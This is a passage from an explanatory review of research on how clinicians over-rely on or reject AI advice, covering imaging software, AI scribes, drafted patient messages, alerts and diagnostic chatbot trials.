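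*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment without AI that provides stronger evidence that searches can be too narrow. Twenty-four radiologists looked for nodules on lung scans, and 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. A mark could plausibly narrow a search in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

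The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues has mixed evidence on this point. With the software, average reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds for residents and from 154 to 118 seconds for neuroradiologists. They may have saved time by skipping parts of the scan or by finding the relevant parts sooner. But according to some feedback, very experienced radiologists tended to search more carefully for further aneurysms once they had found one.

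### Anchoring on a number or category

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. A score or category can become an anchor if the clinician sees it before forming a judgement. If the score or category is wrong, the usual result is a partial commission error, in which the clinician's answer moves towards the wrong output without necessarily matching it.

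Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with software that showed its own estimate. The software ran a real algorithm that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum proportion of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

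In 38 of the 560 aided readings (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone was right after seeing correct advice. Decisions near a cut-off can get worse even when estimates improve on average. Here, estimates were closer to the truth on average with the software, but harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

The 7% is a share of all 560 readings, including those in which the software was right, so it is not the chance that an expert gives in to a wrong output. Some of the 38 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

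To estimate how strongly the software's number pulled on the experts, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × (expert's first estimate) + 0.44 × (software's estimate)

So the experts gave the software almost as much weight as their own earlier judgement. This isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible. The statistical model may also exaggerate the software's influence, because the expert and the software were estimating the same tissue and their numbers would tend to move together even if the expert ignored the software. A supplementary analysis found a weaker but still significant effect when the software was inaccurate. That makes a real influence more likely, but the experts had no sure way of knowing which estimates were inaccurate.

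Suggested categories can have an even larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that links the suspicion of cancer to the next step in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

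| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the trial by Akhtar and colleagues, nobody worked without advice, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The results show that suggestions strongly influenced participants, but cannot distinguish anchoring from deliberate deference, because the ten correct examples had given participants a good reason to trust the system.

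A wrong classification can also be less serious than a missed cancer, and experts often disagree about which category is right. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how such disagreement can change a study's results. In the study, 51 secondary-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised their accuracy by 4.9 points when judged by the labels in a public database. But a panel of one radiologist and two residents judged 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to call, and on the other 27 the gain was only 2.4 points, which could be chance. The direction of the students' over-reliance also depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous images. The students were not clinicians, but the problem affects any experiment in which the correct answer is a matter of judgement.

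### Time pressure

Researchers can add or remove time pressure, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of attention or anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the images. Average reliance on the software, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 readings, both with and without the countdown. But when they made this error under time pressure, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. With only 19 errors in each condition, the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, though by less than two points.

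Time pressure raises *c* in the formula because clinicians can't spend the time a check takes on other patients. A countdown only roughly imitates this pressure, because pathologists are usually short of time from having many cases, and they can choose which ones to hurry. Earlier research outside medicine is also mixed, and in some experiments people under time pressure relied on automation less.

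### Shared responsibility

People may put less effort into a task when they believe someone else is also doing it. A radiologist who thinks of the software as a second reader might search less carefully and so make omission errors. Several readers in Kim's study found it reassuring to have an AI double-check their findings, and readers also said the software encouraged complacency.

Human colleagues have a similar influence. Two people read each mammogram in the UK's screening programme, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that they agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than the second. The readings were therefore not fully independent, although the researchers found no harm to the service's results. A junior second reader may defer to the senior colleague's judgement or feel less responsible for the decision, but agreement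 rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

None of these imaging studies varied who was responsible for the decision, so shared responsibility is a plausible but unproven explanation. In Mosier and Skitka's experiment, making pilots formally accountable did not significantly reduce their errors, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

Bad advice can mislead people whether or not they think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label.

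### A wrong classification that survives contrary evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians who accept a wrong classification abandon it after seeing how patients fare. The two experiments involved 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and was then told whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 others, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

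| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians may have accepted the labels partly because their own choices produced misleading evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to fewer "less sensitive" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would get better but only about 14 of the 30 others, which appears to confirm the labels. To notice the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

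This is harder to apply to the second experiment, because about 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group. But physicians who treated more "highly sensitive" patients saw more recoveries after treatment, about 16 compared with 8, and could have credited the drug for them. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for those patients. Vinas and colleagues caution that this correlation does not establish the cause.

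Some physicians may have misunderstood the rating question. The ratings were almost the same in both experiments, although only one of the drugs worked. These physicians may have rated the proportion of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, rather than the difference the drug made. If so, their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were about right, and their apparent belief in the useless drug was partly due to the misunderstanding. Their ratings for the "less sensitive" group would still be about 20 points too low, so the classification would still have had an effect.

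That effect is well isolated because the two groups of patients differed only in their label. It may have little to do with AI in particular. The same team had found the same pattern among internet users in an earlier version of the experiment that did not present the classification as AI-based. In the first of the new experiments, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how they used the drug.

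The effort of checking only partly explains this result. The outcomes appeared on the screen automatically, but using them to test the labels meant treating some patients who supposedly would not benefit and leaving untreated some who supposedly would. Doctors may be reluctant to do that even with imaginary patients. In real care, physicians would have a patient's history and other findings to compare with the label, so the effect may differ in size.

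### Whether experience protects

Experience reduced over-reliance in most of these studies but did not eliminate it. When the suggestion was wrong, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists gave the right category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong in more than half of those cases. In a 2026 experiment covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases with manipulated AI output, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell by 0.06 on their 0-to-1 scale with each step up in experience band, from under 5 years to over 15. But only two of their 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the study is weak evidence about beginners.

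Confidence was a less reliable guide to how much clinicians relied on the software. The experts in Rosbach's study relied on it slightly less when they had been confident in their unaided estimate. But those who were more confident in their aided estimate had relied on it more, and confidence rose overall when the software was present. Seeing the output may itself make clinicians more confident.

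Previous use of decision support also protected clinicians only modestly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 points among 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by 9 points among the 78 who had.

Experience may protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. Kim's neuroradiologists were not swayed by false marks, and Dratsch's experienced readers were much less likely than beginners to follow a suggestion that was too high. Taib's readers, most of whom had many years' experience, were also good at dismissing false marks, but they missed far more cancers when the software had not marked them. Experts can recognise a marked vessel as harmless, but their expertise can't help with a spot they never examine. This difference is only a hypothesis, because the comparison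 draws on different studies and different organs, but it matches the checking formula's prediction.

Two other studies show how much the results vary by task. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76, including 52 fractures or other positive findings that the AI had missed. But this count excludes every AI error that most of the radiologists accepted. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, although some would presumably have missed it without the AI. With the AI, the same readers' overall score on a standard measure of how well they separated normal from abnormal findings rose from 68.9% to 90.0%.

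## Why clinicians accept wrong generated text

A clinician who checks generated text has to test many statements instead of one mark, and also consider what the text omits. Divided attention and anchoring affect readers of text too. In the checking formula, the chance that an output is right (*p*) is harder to learn for text, checking takes more effort (*c*), and a check catches few omissions (*d*).

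### Reasons that read like a colleague's

Software that marks a finding on a scan may give no reasons for the mark, but a chatbot that proposes a diagnosis can also list the findings for and against it and suggest the next tests, as a colleague would when presenting a case. Coherent reasons are some evidence that a colleague has thought about the patient, but they are weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can write equally coherent reasons for a wrong conclusion.

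In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, an AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, and worsening control is a common reason for that. But according to the full record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. A reader who knew only that the dose had risen would have no reason to doubt the summary's explanation.

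Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors describe how their software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. They also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about having had cancer. That line is more dangerous because a real medical note might contain it.

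Good writing is also a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which healthcare professionals read replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified the source of 73% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors' replies. The AI replies scored higher for empathy and readability but did not differ significantly from the doctors' in accuracy.

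Fluent text could plausibly make clinicians accept more errors, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong advice in polished and in bare form.

### An error rate that keeps changing

A radiologist who uses one detection product for a year can learn roughly how often its marks are false. The error rate of generated text is harder to learn because it depends heavily on the circumstances. In a blinded comparison reported by TechTarget, AI tools wrote notes less consistently than human clinicians when recordings had background noise, speakers wearing face masks or non-native English speakers.

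In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a draft note. Between 13.5% and 43.4% of the notes had at least one verified error, depending on the collection of consultations used. The researchers could not get a version number for any of the products, so a doctor who had learned how one scribe tended to perform might not know when an update had changed it.

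### A trial of misleading advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, directly tested whether wrong generated advice misleads doctors. The trial, which Akhtar and colleagues had registered as *Trust or Verify?*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

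Each physician had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were unmodified for 22 physicians and contained the three planted errors for the other 22. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning. The preprint gives these results:

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
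|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

An adjusted difference estimates the gap between groups as if they were alike in the factors the analysis accounts for. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily be stronger by chance. If the group that received the errors was slightly stronger, the raw scores would understate the harm and adjustment would correct for this, which would explain why the adjusted gaps are larger. The choice between raw and adjusted gaps makes little difference to the conclusion, since both raw gaps lie within the adjusted intervals.

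The averages include three cases in which both groups received unmodified advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the 14-point loss came entirely from the other three, at about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors lowered only those physicians' scores, their loss was about 40 points on each case with planted errors. These figures are rough because a physician who noticed one error may also have become warier of the correct advice.

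The reasoning score also included points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and for choosing sensible next steps, so a physician with the right diagnosis could still lose points by repeating a false reason. The lower top-diagnosis score shows that the errors also affected the physicians' conclusions.

The trial had no unaided group and no untrained group, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none or whether the training helped. The training did not prevent the harm, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a further remedy on 72 physicians trained to use AI.

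At a more realistic error rate of one case in 20, a 28-point loss on each wrong case would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. The registered plan was to compare scores case by case, which gives 264 answers from 44 physicians. Answers from the same physician tend to be similar, so the intervals are too narrow unless the analysis allowed for this.

### From judging to proofreading

In the trial, physicians wrote their own answers and could use or ignore the AI's text. By contrast, a drafted note becomes the record unless someone changes it, so the clinician's task shifts from judging to proofreading. Doctors have to recall the visit and decide what matters when they write a note, but they can proofread one without recalling much.

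Suppose a 62-year-old man sees his doctor about a cough and mentions that he once coughed up a streak of blood. The doctor listens to his chest, does not measure his oxygen level, and orders an X-ray because of the blood. An AI scribe drafts this note:

> 62-year-old man with a two-week cough. No fever. Ex-smoker. Chest clear. Oxygen saturation 98%. Likely viral infection. Plan: chest X-ray this week, then review.

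The note contains about nine statements, and only the oxygen reading is false. To catch it, the doctor has to stop there and ask where the number came from. The reading doesn't conflict with anything else in the note, because 98% is normal and fits with a clear chest. The doctor's memory may not help either, because someone who measures oxygen in most patients with a cough could easily falsely remember doing it this time, much as Mosier and Skitka's pilots remembered signals that had never appeared. A better check is to search the transcript for the reading. If it isn't there, the reading is probably fabricated, unless the software also takes readings from the patient's electronic record.

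The missing blood is harder to catch because the note has no statement about it to question. The X-ray is little help as a clue, since a cough in an ex-smoker might seem reason enough for one. The doctor has to start from the visit instead of the note. One way is to list what led to the plan before opening the draft, then look for each item. Another is to read the whole transcript and check whether everything important reached the note, but a ten-minute consultation might contain 1,500 words and take six minutes to read, while the note takes about ten seconds.

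Automated checkers can have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to Fox's audit, reproduces a prompt whose central instruction is for an AI reviewer to consider each thing in the note "that's worded differently from the transcript". A reviewer that works through the note this way may miss the streak of blood, which the note leaves out.

### Drafted replies to patients

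Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care physicians proofread AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In this simulation, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, four of the 18 drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
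- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four erroneous drafts.

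Physicians also sometimes edited a draft without correcting its error. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each erroneous draft, but no more than nine sent that draft unedited. So at least four physicians per draft made changes but left the error in.

The physicians' opinions gave little sign of this problem. After the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

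Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. The draft offered generic information about stomach viruses, which could have been good advice for a child with one. To see the problem, a physician had to read the original message as a new case, not just look for mistakes in the reply.

Nobody in the study wrote replies without a draft, so some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The misspelled name is more clearly an effect of the drafts, since a physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make the same error.

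In live care, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages received no response, so low use does not necessarily mean that clinicians checked the drafts carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens when a physician works from a draft than of how many wrong messages reach patients.

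These drafts often leave out questions that the patient should have been asked. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* reports shortcomings in how the AI gathered information in 52 of its 139 replies to general messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions, ran too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A physician has to catch those details and also think of the missing questions.

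### Errors in visit notes

Some of the best evidence from real visits comes from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and no problems in about two-thirds.

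In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with a serious error. If each draft contains 30 statements and each statement takes three seconds to check, checking them all would take half an hour a day. That is a modest amount of time to spend catching a serious error, but it could use up much of the time the scribe saves, and the check would still not reveal omissions.

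The physicians rated draft notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterward. They could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. The ratings also don't show which errors remained in the signed notes.

Editing records can't fill that gap, because a physician may read a note without changing it. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

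Clinicians do correct a lot of generated text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at another Californian medical centre. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved medication, while only about 7% swapped lay words for medical ones or the reverse. One edit changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day to "Keppra 500 mg". But every note in the sample had at least one edit, and the study compared drafts with final versions, so an error that survived in both would not appear in its results.

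Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts to avoid relying on the doctor's memory. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes, producing 565 notes. An AI model searched each note for errors, then two models tried to refute the most important possible errors, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those two groups of errors, the figure was 24.8%.

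Many of the errors would be hard to spot from the note alone. Two scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. One replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

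The error rate depended heavily on how much proof the review required. In a sample of 115 notes, the full panel flagged 27.8%. One of its models flagged 96.5% when given a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The "one in three" figure therefore reflects a demanding standard of proof.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33. They also judged 13 candidates that the panel had rejected, without knowing which ones had been rejected, and considered all 13 genuine errors. The panel may have been too strict, or, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians asked to check flagged errors may tend to accept them.

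No clinician edited or signed these notes, so the audit shows which errors a reviewer would have to catch, but not how many a reviewer would miss. The closest available figure is the two-thirds miss rate in Biro's simulation, but it comes from four planted errors in a different kind of document.

### Summaries and later readers

Summaries written by clinicians also contain errors. In the comparison that included the invented reason for a metformin increase, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. AI summaries received the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. A fair test of over-reliance would therefore compare the errors that remain after a clinician reviews an AI summary with the errors in a summary the clinician writes alone.

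Errors that survive review can spread. In *AI Scribe Safety* (2026), the radiologists Sorin and Klang point out that later notes, referrals and AI tools may copy or summarise a signed note. The invented oxygen reading in the cough example could appear in a referral as a measurement, and a specialist who wasn't at the visit could not check it from memory. The streak of blood would be missing from both documents, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

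## Why clinicians reject correct advice

Clinicians also ignore AI output that would have helped them. Sometimes they have good reason to, because most of the output they saw before was wrong. In other cases they give their own reading too much weight, or the advice comes at a bad moment or includes nothing they can check.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose software watches 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it raises an alert for 90% of the patients with the condition. Its specificity is also 90%, so it raises no alert for 90% of the patients without it.

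| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the condition** (100 patients) | 90 | 10 |
| **Does not have it** (9,900 patients) | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, about 8%, are true. A doctor who has answered ten alerts has a 42% chance of having seen only false ones, and a doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 92% of the time. Learning to dismiss alerts is reasonable, as it is with false aneurysm marks. The result is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many needless alerts respond less to all alerts, including the true ones.

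Ignoring alerts still causes misses, because a patient with an alert is about 74 times as likely to have the condition as a patient without one. If 90 flagged patients have the condition and doctors would have noticed 60 of them anyway, ignoring the alerts means missing the other 30. Answering every alert, at five minutes each, takes 90 hours, or three hours for each of those 30 patients. For sepsis, a hospital would probably consider that worthwhile, but the doctor on shift, like the radiologist searching unmarked mammograms, rarely sees the benefit.

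Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts from 990 to 99, so nearly half of all alerts would be true. If the manufacturer did this only by moving the alert threshold, the device would also miss more patients who have the condition.

### Good alerts that clinicians ignored

False alarms don't explain every ignored alert. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. A language model checked the patient's record as the clinician wrote it and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

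Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. Even if all 82 of the less well-rated alerts were among those 232, clinicians rejected at least 150 good ones. The panel considered the response unjustified in 716 cases, so it must have faulted many responses that partly followed the advice.

Clinicians may reject correct advice partly because it fits poorly with their workflow. An alert that appears while the clinician writes up the visit comes too late if the patient has already left with the medicine. Acting on advice can also take time that a busy clinic doesn't have. iAfrica reports that in an earlier study in the same network, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes per patient, compared with 13.0 without it. Clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and managers had to coach them and track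 the alerts they ignored.

### Losing confidence after a visible error

Algorithm aversion can make people reject software that is usually right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lost confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the human.

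Clinical work could strengthen this effect, because some of the software's errors are easier to see than the clinician's own. A radiologist can see on the screen that the software has wrongly marked a harmless vessel, but may not learn for years that they overlooked an aneurysm. They can therefore gather evidence of the software's errors much faster than of their own.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference in lay people, who followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since someone may favour an algorithm until they see it fail.

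In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did. Clinicians are experts who usually have their own opinion, so both effects would make them more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. But *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. These experiments tested forecasts and estimates, so they suggest how clinicians might behave but don't measure it.

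### How radiologists weigh a prediction against their own reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an algorithm published in 2019. They scored the estimates against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

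The algorithm alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the algorithm's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, did improve their accuracy.

The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure or when the algorithm was confident that an abnormality was absent. They did harm when the algorithm was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there. To explain this pattern, the researchers modelled how radiologists combined the two sources:

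log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal radiologist would give the AI's prediction (*b*) and their own reading (*d*) a weight of 1 each, and would count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88 and their *b* was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

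The second mistake can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the software gives this patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, the 30% is evidence for the abnormality. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow that usually leads the software to give 70%, the 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the software's figure as separate from the shadow will raise the estimate instead.

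In the model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, so the losses depend on the second mistake. Telling radiologists to trust the software more would not correct that mistake. General distrust is also unlikely to explain the losses, since only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists were not simply overconfident either, because when they were sure that an abnormality was absent, they would on average have done better to keep their first estimate.

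### Advice with nothing to check

Clinicians may reject correct advice because they see no evidence for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

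| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: took the correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to doubt answers that the model's sources didn't support, because the model was right less often in those cases. But by rejecting this advice, they kept 23 right answers of their own and missed 33 chances to correct wrong ones. Apparent support from the sources made them more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

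The researchers did not vary the passages experimentally, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Physicians may have found it harder to recognise support for an answer they had good reason to doubt. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions.

### Doctors with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

An early trial with a language model drew attention to under-reliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes the trial, which gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases in late 2023. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

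Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it may come from good advice that doctors never received, rather than advice they rejected. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it each case in full, whereas a doctor who typed in a short question may have received a worse answer. The trial did not measure how often doctors saw a correct answer and rejected it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reduced the second problem by having 70 physicians paste whole cases into a customised version of GPT-4, which also compared its assessment with theirs and commented on disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly higher than either assisted group's score. Much of the gap in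 the earlier trial may therefore have come from how doctors used the chatbot, although a comparison across trials can't establish this.

The physicians who answered first were compared with their own initial answers, so part of their improvement could have come from taking a second look. Their transcripts also suggested that the AI's supposedly independent opinion leaned towards the answers they had typed in, so a doctor could mistake a repetition of their own view for confirmation.

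Trials with newer models have found that AI helps doctors, but also that doctors leave some of its good advice unused. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 US generalist physicians in April 2026 on cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better management plans than those with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out the AI's appropriate recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or the AI's advice alone.

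Some physicians barely used the chatbot, and those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. The scoring also rewarded complete plans, and physicians may have left out routine counselling or follow-up because they don't always write it down, not because they rejected it. The result is good evidence that useful advice did not reach the final plan, but weaker evidence that physicians considered and rejected it.

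Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a more integrated tool, which displayed suggestions while 13 physicians interviewed simulated patients. The physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the physicians' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 38.8% if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but making advice easier to accept may also make bad advice easier to accept. One of the researchers worked for the tool's manufacturer.

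### Safety margin or growing source of harm

If doctors with AI do worse than AI alone, their rejections of its advice cause more errors than they prevent, at least on the cases tested. Researchers disagree about whether the benefits of human oversight justify these extra errors.

One side judges doctors' scepticism against care without AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues for comparing physicians supported by AI with physicians working alone, rather than comparing AI with physicians. By that standard, the physicians in the dermatology study succeeded despite the good advice they rejected. Scepticism also protects against software failures that average accuracy doesn't reveal. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

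Others point out that patients lose the benefit of correct advice when clinicians reject it. Wu and colleagues ask what AI is being compared with, since many patients wait a long time for a specialist. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, while following the plan from any of the main models they tested could have done so in at most 24.6%. These figures describe potential harm in written cases if someone followed the plan exactly, not actual injury rates.

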